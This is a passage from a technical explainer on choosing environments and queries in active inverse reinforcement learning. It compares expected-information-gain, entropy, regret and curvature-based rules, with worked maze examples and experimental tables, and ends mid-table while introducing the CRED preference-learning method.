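In this form, the learner would need a new posterior for every demonstration it imagines. Bayes' rule avoids this, because P(R | τ, ξ)/P(R) equals P(τ | R, ξ)/P(τ | ξ). Therefore

EIG(ξ) = E[log P(τ | R, ξ) − log P(τ | ξ)].

Here P(τ | ξ) is the likelihood of the demonstration averaged over the posterior, and the logarithm comes after the averaging. An environment scores highly if the demonstrations produced under each reward are much more likely under that reward than on average over the posterior.

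Maze 2 from the first section is a simple example. Rewards A and B are equally likely, and the demonstrator takes the path that suits their reward with probability 0.9. Averaged over the two rewards, each path has a probability of 0.5. If the demonstrator takes the expected path, the learner gains log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. If the demonstrator takes the other path, the demonstration is misleading and the learner loses 2.32 bits. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or 0.53 bits. An optimal demonstrator would give one bit, the most the learner can gain about two equally likely rewards. Maze 1 gives zero bits because A and B predict the same behaviour there.

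Each repeat of a demonstration is expected to give less information than the one before. After one trip through maze 2, the learner is 90% sure of one reward, and a second trip has an expected gain of only 0.21 bits. *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (2011) gives the general rule that two experiments together never have a higher expected gain than the sum of their separate expected gains.

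The information rule and the regret rule can rank environments differently. One fork in the previous section had a 1% chance of a reward of 100 on the left and a certain reward of 1 on the right. Its regret score was 0.99, higher than the 0.5 for the fork with x and y. With an optimal demonstrator, its expected information gain is only 0.08 bits, while the fork with x and y gives 1 bit. The information score would stay at 0.08 bits even if the possible reward were a million, because it depends on the probabilities and not on how much reward a mistake would lose.

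### Unpredictable behaviour and informative behaviour

The same quantity can be written as a difference between two entropies:

EIG(ξ) = (entropy of the demonstration, as the learner predicts it) − (average entropy of the demonstration once the reward is known).

The first term is the behavioural entropy, which measures how unsure the learner is about what the demonstrator will do. The second is the part of that uncertainty that comes from noise. In maze 2, the behavioural entropy is 1 bit, noise accounts for 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits are information about the reward function.

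Without the second term, the rule would favour any environment where the demonstrator is hard to predict, including some that give no information about the reward. Suppose the demonstrator starts in a trap where five actions all have the same effect. A Boltzmann demonstrator picks each of them with probability 1/5, whatever the reward. The behavioural entropy of one action is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, more than twice that of maze 2, but the information is zero. Watching the demonstrator in the trap again never lowers this entropy, so a rule based on entropy alone can keep selecting the trap forever.

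In *AMBER*, Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues (2024) present an algorithm that designs whole environments by maximising entropy. They report, from theory and experiments, that it finds informative environments efficiently and improves reward learning.

Maximising behavioural entropy is justified if the reward and the environment together fix the demonstrator's path, because the noise term is then zero and entropy equals information. It is also justified if the noise term is the same in every candidate environment, since leaving it out then doesn't change their ranking. For example, a demonstrator might take the wrong branch 10% of the time at every fork, in mazes that all lead through the same number of forks. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) describes a similar argument for choosing where to take measurements. The total entropy of all the sites is fixed, so measuring the sites with the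 highest joint entropy leaves the least uncertainty about the rest.

A Boltzmann demonstrator generally violates this condition. Its choices are most random where the options are almost equally good, and some mazes have many more such choices than others. Maximising entropy would then favour mazes with many of these near-ties. Even an optimal demonstrator can violate the condition if it chooses randomly between equally good options, or if random wind in the grid makes its path unpredictable. In all these cases, the learner needs to subtract the entropy due to this randomness, which gives the expected information gain.

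### Estimating the gain

The learner usually can't calculate the averages exactly. Bajgar and colleagues start from a nested Monte Carlo estimate, which means that one average over random samples sits inside another. For each candidate, the learner does the following:

1. Draw some reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each one, simulate a few demonstrations by a Boltzmann demonstrator with that reward.
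3. Calculate the likelihood of each simulated demonstration under the reward that produced it, and its average likelihood under all the sampled rewards.
4. Take the logarithm of both numbers, subtract the second from the first, and average the result over all the simulated demonstrations.

The transition probabilities are the same under every reward, so they cancel, and the learner only needs the probabilities of the actions.

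The estimate is biased because the logarithm of an average over a few samples does not, on average, equal the logarithm of the true value. *Efficient Bayesian experimentation using an expected information gain lower bound* (2015) shows that, in the standard version, the number of outer samples controls the random error and the number of inner samples controls the bias. The bias does little harm if it leaves the ranking of the candidates unchanged. Bajgar and colleagues used 20 sampled rewards with two simulated demonstrations each. The inner average includes the reward that produced the demonstration, so it is always at least 1/20 of the demonstration's likelihood under that reward. No candidate can score above log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, so two very informative candidates near that limit might look equally good.

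Simulating the same number of demonstrations for every candidate also wastes effort on candidates that are clearly poor. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this with Bayesian optimisation. The learner first runs a few simulations for each candidate to get an estimated gain μ and an uncertainty σ. It then runs the next simulation for the candidate with the highest μ + 3σ, updates that candidate's μ and σ, and repeats until the computing budget runs out. This favours candidates that look good or that the learner still knows little about. In their tests, plain nested Monte Carlo needed about twice as many simulations to match this method. The extra bookkeeping raised the time for this step from 6.2 to 6.6 seconds, while sampling the posterior took about 20 seconds either way.

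In these tests the candidates were starting states in one fixed environment, which keeps the calculation manageable. Sampling the posterior already produces the Q-values of every state under each sampled reward, so the learner can predict how a demonstrator with that reward would act from any starting state. Q-values change when the dynamics change, so they would have to be recomputed for each new environment. To choose among 100 mazes with 20 sampled rewards, the learner would have to solve 2,000 planning problems before each demonstration, and Bayesian optimisation as described here would not remove that computation.

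### The gridworld tests and the jail

The first test used a 6-by-6 grid with a goal worth 100, ordinary squares worth −1, and squares of mud, water and lava. The learner was given the type of every square but not the rewards of mud, water and lava, which could be anything from −100 to 0. The bottom-left corner was a "jail" that the agent could enter but never leave. The second test used a 7-by-7 grid where every square had its own random reward. The simulated demonstrators were quite noisy, with β = 1. Bajgar and colleagues averaged their results over 10 random sets of rewards in the first grid and 16 in the second.

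Choosing the starting state by expected information gain worked better in both grids than choosing it at random or by either of two entropy rules. One rule chose the state with the highest entropy in its Q-values. The other, which Kweon and colleagues proposed in 2023, added up the entropy of the predicted actions along the demonstration. Expected information gain left the least entropy in the posterior, and the policies trained on its results earned the most reward.

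In the first grid, the action-entropy rule started every demonstration in the jail. A demonstration that starts there stays there, and all five actions are equivalent at every step. The researchers had to cut these demonstrations off after 15 steps. Each one had about 35 bits of action entropy, or 2.3 bits per step, but gave no information about the three unknown rewards. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* repeated the test with 16 random sets of rewards and found the same failure. Two information-based rules led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 cases.

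The researchers included the jail specifically to show this weakness, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem arises. The second grid is better evidence. There, the action-entropy rule beat random selection at first and then levelled off. Early on, the demonstrator is hard to predict mainly because the learner knows little about the reward, but later most of the remaining unpredictability comes from the demonstrator's own randomness. The rule based on Q-values had a similar problem in the first grid, where it started well but then kept returning to states whose uncertainty the demonstrations couldn't reduce. In the second grid it was no better than random selection.

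Bajgar and colleagues also compared whole demonstrations with single actions. A whole demonstration gave more information than one action in one chosen state, but this advantage mostly disappeared in the first grid, where one action in a well-chosen state could reveal almost all the information. When the learner could ask about as many separate states as a demonstration contained, about eight or nine, it learned more from them than from the demonstration because it could choose each state. Which to use therefore depends on how much effort each takes. For example, driving through a simulator for a minute is easier than labelling dozens of unrelated snapshots. Cui and Niekum, who propose queries about whole trajectories, also point out that people aren't used to working out the best action in a single state without its context.

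These tests varied only the starting state, although the method also allows a choice of dynamics. A new starting state shows the learner more of the demonstrator's policy in the same environment, but the learner still can't distinguish two rewards that lead to the same policy there. The results are good evidence for subtracting the noise, but they don't show how much the rule would gain from choosing between different mazes. Villin and colleagues test an information-based choice of dynamics, using a different measure of information.

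### Asking about states in one environment

Work on choosing what to ask a demonstrator began with single states. In *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009), the learner picks a state in a known environment and sees which action the demonstrator takes there. For each action in a state, the learner divides the range of probabilities from 0 to 1 into intervals, works out how much of the posterior places the action's probability in each interval, and calculates the entropy of this distribution. It then asks about the state with the highest average entropy across actions.

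In their simplest example, an agent moves along a line of 21 points from −1 to 1 and wants to reach a peak at 0.15. The learner first sees what the agent does near the two ends. It then asks about 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, closing in on the peak from both sides much like a binary search. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) later built a query method explicitly on binary search.

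The jail does not seem to be a problem for the 2009 rule, although Bajgar and colleagues list it as one. Every reward gives the same action probabilities in the jail, so the whole posterior falls into one interval and the entropy is zero. The jail is a problem only for rules that measure the entropy of the action itself.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning* points out a different weakness in the 2009 rule, which counts uncertainty about how strongly the demonstrator prefers an action even when the learner already knows which action is best. Suppose two equally likely rewards give the best action probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. The rule scores this state at 1 bit, the same as a state where the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. But observing one action gives 0.53 bits of information in the second state and only 0.09 in the first, where it wouldn't change what the learner should do.

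The benefit of choosing questions also depends on the prior. In a 15-by-15 grid where only the goal's position was unknown, Lopes and colleagues' method needed about a third as many answers as random questions to reach the same error. In a 10-by-10 grid with an independent reward for every square, it had no clear advantage. They explain that an answer about one square then gives little information about the others, so the learner has to ask about nearly every square.

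These methods all assume that the learner knows the dynamics. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) drops this assumption. Its algorithm, AceIRL, has to explore the environment while it collects the demonstrator's advice. In the paper's example, a person recommends the path to a carrot instead of the path to a treasure. The person may still prefer the treasure if it is very hard to reach, so the learner can't interpret the advice until it has explored the paths.

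AceIRL maintains an upper bound on the error that its estimates of the dynamics and the demonstrator's policy could cause in its own policy. It explores where this bound is high, and the full version focuses on policies that might still be optimal. In the worst case, the number of samples it needs grows with the fifth power of the episode length and with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error. Uniform sampling has a guarantee of the same order when the learner can test any action in any state without having to travel there.

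This guarantee concerns the set of all rewards that fit the demonstrator's policy in that one environment. Asking about more states can't narrow the set further. Only different dynamics, a different discount factor or prior knowledge can do that.

### A guarantee for noisy demonstrators

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning* gives the first guarantee of this kind for Boltzmann demonstrators. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the learner's policy has a regret below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner can meet this standard without knowing the reward precisely, so the paper's rule, PAC-EIG, measures information about the learner's mistakes. In each state, the rule compares the learner's planned action with every alternative and classifies it as correct, approximately correct or not correct. The action is approximately correct if it is worse than the alternative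 by less than ε(1 − γ). The learner then asks the question with the highest expected information gain about these classifications.

The proof first supposes that no policy meets the standard yet. Some state must then have a probability of at least δ/|S| that the planned action there is clearly worse than the best one, where |S| is the number of states. The learner always plans the action that is most likely to be optimal, so there is also a probability of at least 1/|A| that the planned action is right, where |A| is the number of actions. A Boltzmann demonstrator would behave differently in the two cases, so watching it in that state has an expected gain of at least

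δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|).

The learner's initial uncertainty about the classifications is finite. Dividing it by this minimum gain gives a limit on the expected number of questions.

The limit is far too large to be useful for planning. For a 100-state grid with four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion questions. In the 10-by-10 test from the previous section, the learner met the standard for ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 questions, using a variant of the rule that gives more weight to states its policy visits often. The unweighted rule did about as well as one that measured information about the reward, so the weighting seems to be why the variant did better.

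In 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed a simpler rule, in which the learner asks about the state where its regret could plausibly be largest, measured by a high percentile of the posterior. On the 8-by-8 grid, this rule performed about as well as the information rules. But it can pick the wrong question when the regret comes from a later decision. In one example from *PAC Apprenticeship Learning*, the agent wins or loses 2 at its first choice and then 10 at its second, and the learner doesn't know which actions win. With γ = 0.9, the possible regret is 11 from the first state and 10 from the second, so the rule asks about the first. Learning the correct first action would leave an average regret of 9.5, while learning the correct second action would leave 1. A whole demonstration from the first state would show both choices, so this mistake matters only when the learner asks for one action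 at a time.

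## Choosing environments by how sensitive behaviour is to the reward

Bajgar and colleagues score an environment by averaging over many rewards sampled from a posterior. Villin and colleagues need only a single estimate. They calculate how much the demonstrator's behaviour in each environment would change if the reward were slightly different. A few demonstrations are enough to measure a part of the reward if behaviour is very sensitive to it, but no number will help if behaviour isn't sensitive to it at all.

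In their setting, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), and the learner estimates the weights θ. The demonstrator is entropy-regularised with a known inverse temperature η, and acts for H steps without discounting. In each of n rounds, the learner picks one environment from a finite set and observes m demonstrations there. The learner aims to keep regret low in the candidate environment where its estimate does worst. Regret includes the entropy bonus, so a policy can lose value by being too predictable as well as by collecting too little reward.

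### Curvature as information

Suppose the demonstrator makes a single choice at a fork. The left path leads to x, worth θₓ, and the right path leads to y, worth θᵧ. Including the entropy bonus, the best value the demonstrator can achieve is

V* = (1/η) log(exp(ηθₓ) + exp(ηθᵧ)).

The slope of V* with respect to the reward at x is p, the probability that the demonstrator goes to x. Its curvature is the rate at which p changes with that reward, which is ηp(1 − p).

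With η = 1, the curvature is 0.25 if the demonstrator takes each path half the time, but only about 0.01 if they go left 99% of the time. The learner would need about 25 times as many demonstrations in the second case to measure the reward equally well. If both rewards rise by the same amount, p stays the same, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the fork gives no information about such a change.

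With many weights, the curvature in environment P becomes a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H_P. The curvature along a direction v, a combination of changes to the weights, is vᵀH_P v. Villin and colleagues call H_P the information that the environment provides. Apart from a factor of η, it equals the Fisher information of one demonstration, the standard statistical measure of how precisely data can determine a parameter.

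The learner can estimate the Hessian by simulation, using the formula

H_P(θ) = η E[A Aᵀ].

The vector A is calculated for one simulated demonstration. At each step, it adds the difference between the feature totals expected after the chosen action and those expected on average from that state. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, A is the demonstration's feature totals minus their average. Random wind also changes the feature totals, but A excludes this effect because it carries no information about the reward. The jail in the previous section would score zero for a similar reason.

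### Estimating the weights

After each round, the learner fits the weights to all the demonstrations so far by minimising a sum of losses, one for each round. Leaving out one refinement, the loss for a round in environment P is

V*_P(θ) − θ · φ̂,

where φ̂ is the average of the feature totals in that round's demonstrations. V* is the most that a demonstrator with weights θ could have achieved, and θ · φ̂ is the reward that the demonstrator collected according to those weights. As in the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, minimising the loss brings the predicted feature totals as close as possible to the observed ones.

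The refinement deals with directions that have no curvature. Suppose the demonstrator can't affect the weather, and it happens to be sunnier than usual during the demonstrations. The learner would raise the weight on sunshine to match, but this has no effect on the policy or the weather, so the estimate would keep rising until it reached the largest weight allowed. Villin and colleagues therefore project the loss onto the directions that have some curvature in that environment and ignore the rest. They trace the ignored directions to potential shaping and to rewards in states that the demonstrator can't reach. These directions are the same for every reward, so the learner can find them before the first demonstration by simulating a policy that acts at random.

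*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses the single-environment case and shows that this kind of loss is convex, so the learner can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Maximum likelihood gives the same answer when the dynamics are deterministic, but its loss is generally not convex when they are random. The paper also proves that the squared error in the weights, measured relative to the curvature, shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. When the dynamics are deterministic and the reward model is correct, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Villin and colleagues extend the analysis to several environments that the learner chooses as it goes.

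### Choosing the environment with the most left to reveal

The learner adds up the Hessians of all the environments it has observed, counting repeats, to get the accumulated information H_k. Once it has enough information, the true weights θ* lie close to its estimate θ_k with high probability:

(θ_k − θ*)ᵀ H_k (θ_k − θ*) ≤ β².

Apart from logarithmic factors, β² shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of demonstrations per round. The inequality describes an ellipsoid around the estimate that is narrower in directions where the learner has more information.

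For example, suppose the only unknown weights are those for mud and water. The learner has accumulated information of 10 about mud and 0.1 about water, written (10, 0.1). The mud weight is within β/√10, or 0.32β, of its estimate, and the water weight is within β/√0.1, or 3.2β. The learner can choose between a muddy maze, which offers information of (5, 0), and a flooded maze, which offers (0, 1).

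The muddy maze offers more information in total, but the learner already knows a lot about mud. Villin and colleagues therefore compare what an environment offers with what the learner already has. They define the gain of environment P as the largest such ratio in any direction:

g(P) = max over v of (vᵀH_P v) / (vᵀH_k v).

The muddy maze has a gain of 5/10, or 0.5, and the flooded maze has a gain of 1/0.1, or 10, so the learner chooses the flooded maze. The accumulated information becomes (10, 1.1), and the gain of the flooded maze falls to 1/1.1, or 0.91. This is still higher than the muddy maze's 0.5, so the learner chooses the flooded maze again. Its gain then falls to 0.48, so the learner chooses the muddy maze next.

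Villin and colleagues prove that the gain also limits the current estimate's regret, which is at most g(P)β² in any candidate environment after the warm-up described below. At the start of the example, the water weight could be wrong by 3.2β. Behaviour in the flooded maze has a sensitivity of 1 to that weight, so the regret there is at most 1 × (3.2β)², or about 10β². In the muddy maze, the limit is 5 × (0.32β)², or about 0.5β². The learner therefore chooses the environment with the highest limit on regret. This rule resembles the regret rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues but needs less computation. ED-AIRL trains extra policies for every environment it considers, while this method reuses the policies it computed when fitting the weights.

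The experiments use a slightly different score, log det(I + M), where M is the matrix H_P rescaled by the accumulated information. The gain is the largest eigenvalue of M, so it depends only on the direction with the largest ratio, while the log-determinant counts every direction. Suppose one environment has a ratio of 1 in a single direction, and another has a ratio of 0.9 in each of ten. The first has a slightly higher gain, but the second has a much higher log-determinant, 6.4 compared with 0.7. If the posterior were Gaussian, with a precision proportional to the accumulated information, half the log-determinant would be roughly the expected information gain. The main guarantee holds for both scores.

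The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Find the directions with some curvature in each candidate environment.
2. Cycle through the candidates for a warm-up period, then fit the weights.
3. Estimate every candidate's Hessian at the current weights and choose the environment with the highest score.
4. Observe the demonstrator there, fit the weights again, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

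### Why there is a warm-up

The gains depend on the curvature at the true weights. The learner doesn't know these weights, so it uses its current estimate, and a poor estimate can be misleading. Suppose x and y are worth the same at the fork, but the learner thinks x is worth 5 more. With η = 1, it calculates a curvature of 0.007 when the true value is 0.25. It would underrate the fork by a factor of almost 40 and might not choose it.

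The proof therefore needs an estimate that is already close to the truth. If the estimated weights are off by a distance D, the curvature is off by a factor of at most exp(RD), where R = ηBH(H + 1) and B is the length of the longest feature vector. This limit comes from a property called pseudo-self-concordance. The warm-up lasts until the learner has enough information in every identifiable direction to guarantee that RD is at most 1. The estimated curvatures are then within a factor of e (about 2.7) of the true ones. The estimated gains are within a factor of e² (about 7.4), which is accurate enough for the proof.

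This is extremely cautious. In the experiments, η is 20, H is 100 and B is 1, so R is 202,000. Even if the reward had only one identifiable direction, meeting the condition with 95% confidence would take more than 7 million rounds of one demonstration each, whereas the experiments had 100 rounds. The learner can't calculate the exact length of the warm-up, because that depends on the true weights. It can calculate an upper limit that Villin and colleagues give, but this limit contains the factor exp(202,000).

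These numbers are huge partly because the value of R comes from a worst case in which every action changes all the remaining features as much as possible. The condition also requires information in every direction before the learner starts to choose, although choosing by gain already favours directions with little information. Villin and colleagues suggest that the method works well without a warm-up for this reason. In practice, they treat the length of the warm-up as a setting and use a third of the budget for it.

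### What the theory guarantees

Suppose the learner follows the rule after the warm-up, and the warm-up takes at most half the rounds. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret in every candidate environment is at most a constant times

d⋆ d_U log(nm) log(η d⋆ nm/δ) / (nm).

Here nm is the total number of demonstrations, and d_U is the number of directions that at least one candidate environment can reveal. The factor d⋆ accounts for noise in the demonstrations and equals d_U/η when the dynamics are deterministic. Ignoring the logarithms, doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound on regret. Regret shrinks at the same rate as the squared error in the weights because, near the best policy, a small error causes regret proportional to its square.

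The number of candidate environments doesn't appear in the formula because the determinant of the accumulated information can grow only so fast, which limits the gains. Choosing an environment with gain g multiplies the determinant by at least 1 + g. In the example, choosing the flooded maze raised it from 10 × 0.1 = 1 to 10 × 1.1 = 11. But the information in each direction can grow only in proportion to the number of rounds, so the determinant can grow only about as fast as n to the power d_U. Large gains therefore can't continue for long, and after n rounds the highest remaining gain is at most of the order of d_U log(n)/n.

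Round-robin selection has a similar guarantee, but with the number of environments in place of d_U. If one environment is informative and 999 are redundant, round-robin takes nearly all its demonstrations from the redundant ones. The guarantee for choosing by gain is better only if there are more environments than identifiable directions. The experiments below used at most 100 environments, while the rewards had 100 or 245 unknown weights, most of them identifiable. The warm-up was also far shorter than the proof requires. The theory therefore doesn't predict the advantage found in the experiments.

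For an environment outside the candidate set, the limit has an extra term, proportional to g⊥(P)B_θ². B_θ is the largest allowed size of the weight vector, and g⊥(P) measures how sensitive behaviour in the new environment is to directions that none of the candidates reveals. Only a different set of candidates can reduce this term, so collecting more demonstrations won't help.

The guarantee also allows several demonstrations per round, which is useful when changing the environment takes a lot of work. The regret bound depends on the total number of demonstrations, nm, as long as the number per round, m, is at most ηd⋆H², which is at least 10,000 when H is 100. Beyond that, extra demonstrations in the same round no longer improve the bound.

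The earlier guarantee by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour required every policy to visit every state with some minimum probability. A maze with closed-off squares violates this. Villin and colleagues don't need the condition, because they treat the rewards in unreachable states as directions that the environment can't reveal.

### Four types of candidate set

The first experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each state-action pair had its own weight, so there were 100 weights to estimate. For each run, Villin and colleagues built a set of 10 deterministic candidate environments, using principal angles to control how much they differed:

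- **Equivalent:** a reward learned in one environment transfers perfectly to the others.
- **Similar:** rewards transfer well between all the environments.
- **Uniformly diverse:** rewards transfer about equally poorly between all pairs.
- **Arbitrarily diverse:** some environments have a lot in common and others stand apart.

The uniformly diverse sets were less diverse than planned. The search target was a second principal angle of 45 degrees between environments, but the average was only about 2 degrees, compared with about 33 degrees in the arbitrarily diverse sets.

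Each method received one demonstration per round for 100 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. In the equivalent sets, all the methods performed similarly because there was nothing to gain from choosing. As the sets became more diverse, methods limited to one environment stopped improving. Choosing by information helped most in the arbitrarily diverse sets, where the learner concentrated on the five environments most similar to the rest and on the most isolated one. The isolated environment presumably provided information that the others couldn't. In the uniformly diverse sets, the learner's choices were close to round-robin.

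The researchers then tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments with random dynamics. The table shows the regret in the worst of these, multiplied by 100, with standard errors. "Active only" chooses environments by information from the first round onward, and "two-phase" begins with a warm-up of a third of the budget.

| Method | Uniformly diverse candidates | Arbitrarily diverse candidates |
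|---|---|---|
| Active only | 2.86 ± 0.02 | 12.63 ± 0.14 |
| Two-phase | 2.93 ± 0.02 | 13.63 ± 0.15 |
| Regret rule | 3.32 ± 0.02 | 16.52 ± 0.22 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 ± 0.02 | 19.59 ± 0.19 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 ± 0.16 | 24.36 ± 0.09 |
| GAIL | 26.62 ± 0.37 | 96.06 ± 0.42 |
| Behavioural cloning | 15.05 ± 0.18 | 20.01 ± 0.10 |
| RIME | 4.91 ± 0.03 | 24.47 ± 0.34 |

With uniformly diverse candidates, most of the improvement over observing a single environment came from observing several. The active-only method had 9% less regret than round-robin, and the regret rule did slightly worse than round-robin. With arbitrarily diverse candidates, the active-only method had 36% less regret than round-robin and 24% less than the regret rule.

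All the rules in this comparison, including the regret rule, used the same fitting method, which returns single estimates instead of a posterior. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the approximation in ED-AIRL than about the Bayesian version in ED-BIRL. Villin and Dimitrakakis helped develop both the regret rule and the new method. The experiments didn't include expected information gain, so they don't show how a full Bayesian calculation would compare.

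The warm-up never helped, and in the arbitrarily diverse sets, regret in the candidate environments rose steadily with its length. A warm-up of a third of the budget raised regret by about 15%, and using round-robin for the whole budget roughly tripled it. Villin and colleagues see a short warm-up as a small sacrifice that protects against misleading early estimates.

They also tested a version that chooses all the environments in advance, using the Hessians for a reward of zero. This would suit a demonstrator who is available only once. With arbitrarily diverse candidates and the log-determinant score, its regret in the new environments was 13.54, slightly higher than the 12.63 for the version that chose environments as it went along. But in the maze test, it did worse than round-robin.

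### The maze test

The second set of experiments used 7-by-7 mazes with the start in the top-left corner. The agent could move in four directions or wait, and it earned a reward only by waiting on one of three goal squares. The learner started without this information about the reward and had to estimate a separate weight for each of the 245 state-action pairs. It chose from 100 mazes, ranging from nearly empty ones to ones where the nearest goal was about 44 steps away. In roughly a third of them, walls cut off all three goals.

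Active-only selection, which skips the warm-up, needed 20 demonstrations to match the worst-case regret that round-robin reached after 100, one per maze. The two-phase version caught up with active-only selection after about 60 demonstrations. The new rule also beat round-robin and the regret rule when there were only 5 or 20 mazes to choose from. Skipping the warm-up helped more as the number of mazes increased, because one cycle through 100 mazes would use up the whole budget.

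### Why unsolvable mazes were informative

"Active only" often chose mazes where the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that such mazes "yield no information at all" and counted avoiding them as an advantage of their rule.

Villin and colleagues explain that the information comes from the demonstrator's random movement among the squares within reach. Suppose the learner suspects that waiting on one of these squares is worth 0.1. With η = 20, a demonstrator on that square would wait on the last step with probability 0.65 if the learner were right, and 0.2 if waiting there were worth nothing. A demonstrator who crosses the square without waiting is therefore evidence against the suspicion.

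Curvature explains why these demonstrations can be more informative than successful ones. In a solvable maze, the demonstrator walks to a goal and mostly waits there, so they visit few squares. Their choices are also so one-sided that a small change in the reward would barely affect them. In an open maze with no reachable goal, they visit many squares and choose evenly between the actions, and behaviour is most sensitive to the reward when choices are even.

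The amount of space the demonstrator has to move in explains the disagreement between the two papers better than how it chooses actions. The Boltzmann demonstrator used by Kleine Buening and colleagues also chooses at random when all actions are equally good, but some of their random mazes trapped it in a small area, and in one of their continuous mazes it couldn't move at all. If rewards depend only on the state, the learner can't infer anything about them from an agent that can't move, but it can still learn where the goals aren't from an agent in a large closed-off area with no goal.

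The papers also measure success differently. Under ordinary regret, a mistaken reward causes no regret in a maze without reachable goals. Villin and colleagues include the entropy bonus in their regret, so a policy that settles on one worthless square loses value even in an unsolvable maze. With five actions and η = 20, a policy that always takes the same action loses ln(5)/20, or about 0.08, per step, and about 8 over 100 steps. Since their score is the regret in the worst maze, and a third of the mazes are unsolvable, the learner has to find out that ordinary squares are worth nothing.

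The new rule also reduced the error in the weights faster, and that measure doesn't depend on the entropy bonus. But 242 of the 245 weights are zero, so learning that ordinary squares are alike also reduces this error a lot. A learner that assumed from the start that most squares have no reward would probably gain less from unsolvable mazes.

A human demonstrator might not behave this way. Someone shut in a maze with nothing to reach may stop moving, and few people would walk around at random for 100 steps. The learner would then infer that waiting on the square where the person stopped is rewarding. Anyone using the method with people may want to remove unsolvable environments from the candidate set, or first check how people behave in them.

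### Where the method applies

The method needs a finite set of candidate environments and features known in advance, and Villin and colleagues tested it only on small problems with a finite number of states. With a separate weight for every state-action pair, the features can represent any reward in these problems, but the Hessian then has one row per pair. A 100-by-100 grid with five actions would need a matrix with 50,000 rows for each environment. Larger problems therefore need a short list of features, and if the list leaves out something the demonstrator cares about, the guarantee no longer covers the true reward.

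Most of the computation goes into fitting the weights rather than choosing the environments. In the experiments, each fit took 100 steps, and each step required solving a planning problem for every different environment observed so far. These problems are quick to solve on a small grid, but in a robotics simulator each could require training a policy from scratch. Villin and colleagues suggest training one policy that takes the dynamics as an input, so that it works in all the environments.

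They also suggest representing the reward with a neural network and using the outputs of its last hidden layer as the features. The learner would then calculate the curvature only for the final layer's weights, which keeps the matrices small. But the hidden layers would change during training, and the current proof assumes fixed features.

The experiments used only simulated demonstrators, which followed the assumed model exactly and at the assumed temperature. The theory allows for a wrongly assumed temperature, but this introduces an error that more demonstrations can't remove. It doesn't cover a demonstrator who is exactly optimal. A very large η can approximate one, but R grows in proportion to η, so the warm-up the proof requires becomes even longer.

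## Designing environments for comparison questions and for reward designers

Every method so far needs a demonstrator who can act in any environment the learner picks. Many people can't control a seven-joint robot arm, but they can say which of two movements they prefer. In preference learning, the learner shows a person two trajectories, asks which is better, and updates its posterior over rewards. The environment still matters because it limits which trajectories the learner can show.

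### Easy questions and informative questions

Researchers usually model the answer to a comparison question as a Boltzmann choice between two whole trajectories instead of between single actions. The learner has to find the weights on known features, such as a trajectory's length and the distance it covers on each terrain.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short asphalt road or a detour over grass, and the learner considers two sets of weights equally likely. The road is better by 2 under the first set, and the detour is better by 2 under the second. With β = 1, a person gives the answer that matches their weights 88% of the time, and the expected information gain is 0.47 bits. If the routes differed by only 0.1, the person would give the matching answer 52% of the time, and the gain would be less than 0.002 bits.

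So questions with a high expected information gain tend to be easy to answer. This matters because robots that ask difficult questions can frustrate people, as *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) notes. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a learner that tries only to halve the range of possible speeds. It might ask whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, which hardly anyone could answer. The paper also shows that choosing questions by the volume they remove, much as Amin and Singh choose mazes, doesn't produce easy ones.

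In some environments, the learner has no useful comparison question to ask. If every street is paved, a person who hates grass and one who hates asphalt both want the shortest route, so no choice of routes can distinguish them.

### How CRED searches for a question

CRED (counterfactual reasoning and environment design) chooses the environment and the two trajectories together. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) introduced it in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*. For each question, the learner does the following:

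1. Propose an environment.
2. Sample reward weights from the posterior, and keep a few that differ from each other as much as possible.
3. Find the best trajectory in that environment for each set of weights.
4. Calculate the expected information gain for every pair of these trajectories, and keep the best pair.
5. Use the result to propose another environment, and repeat until the computing budget runs out.

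The person then sees the best pair found in any of the environments. The proposals in step 5 come from Bayesian optimisation, which Bajgar and colleagues used to choose starting states. "Counterfactual reasoning" refers to steps 2 to 4, where the learner works out what the robot would do if each set of weights were the true one.

The person only looks at pictures of two routes and nobody has to act in the chosen environment, so the learner can change a road from asphalt to grass without building anything. But a 15-by-15 grid has 225 squares whose terrain can change, which is too many for Bayesian optimisation to search well. Tung and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each map into a short list of numbers, and searched over those numbers.

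### Tests with simulated people

The 2025 tests used ten simulated people with different weights. In the gridworld, the learner asked its questions on one map of brick, gravel, sand and grass, and the researchers tested the learned rewards on three other maps. In the second test, the learner asked about a made-up network of 9 junctions and 12 streets, and the researchers tested the rewards on real streets from OpenStreetMap. The table shows the average percentage of reward lost in the test environments.

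| Method | Gridworld | Street map |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.70 | 0.01 |
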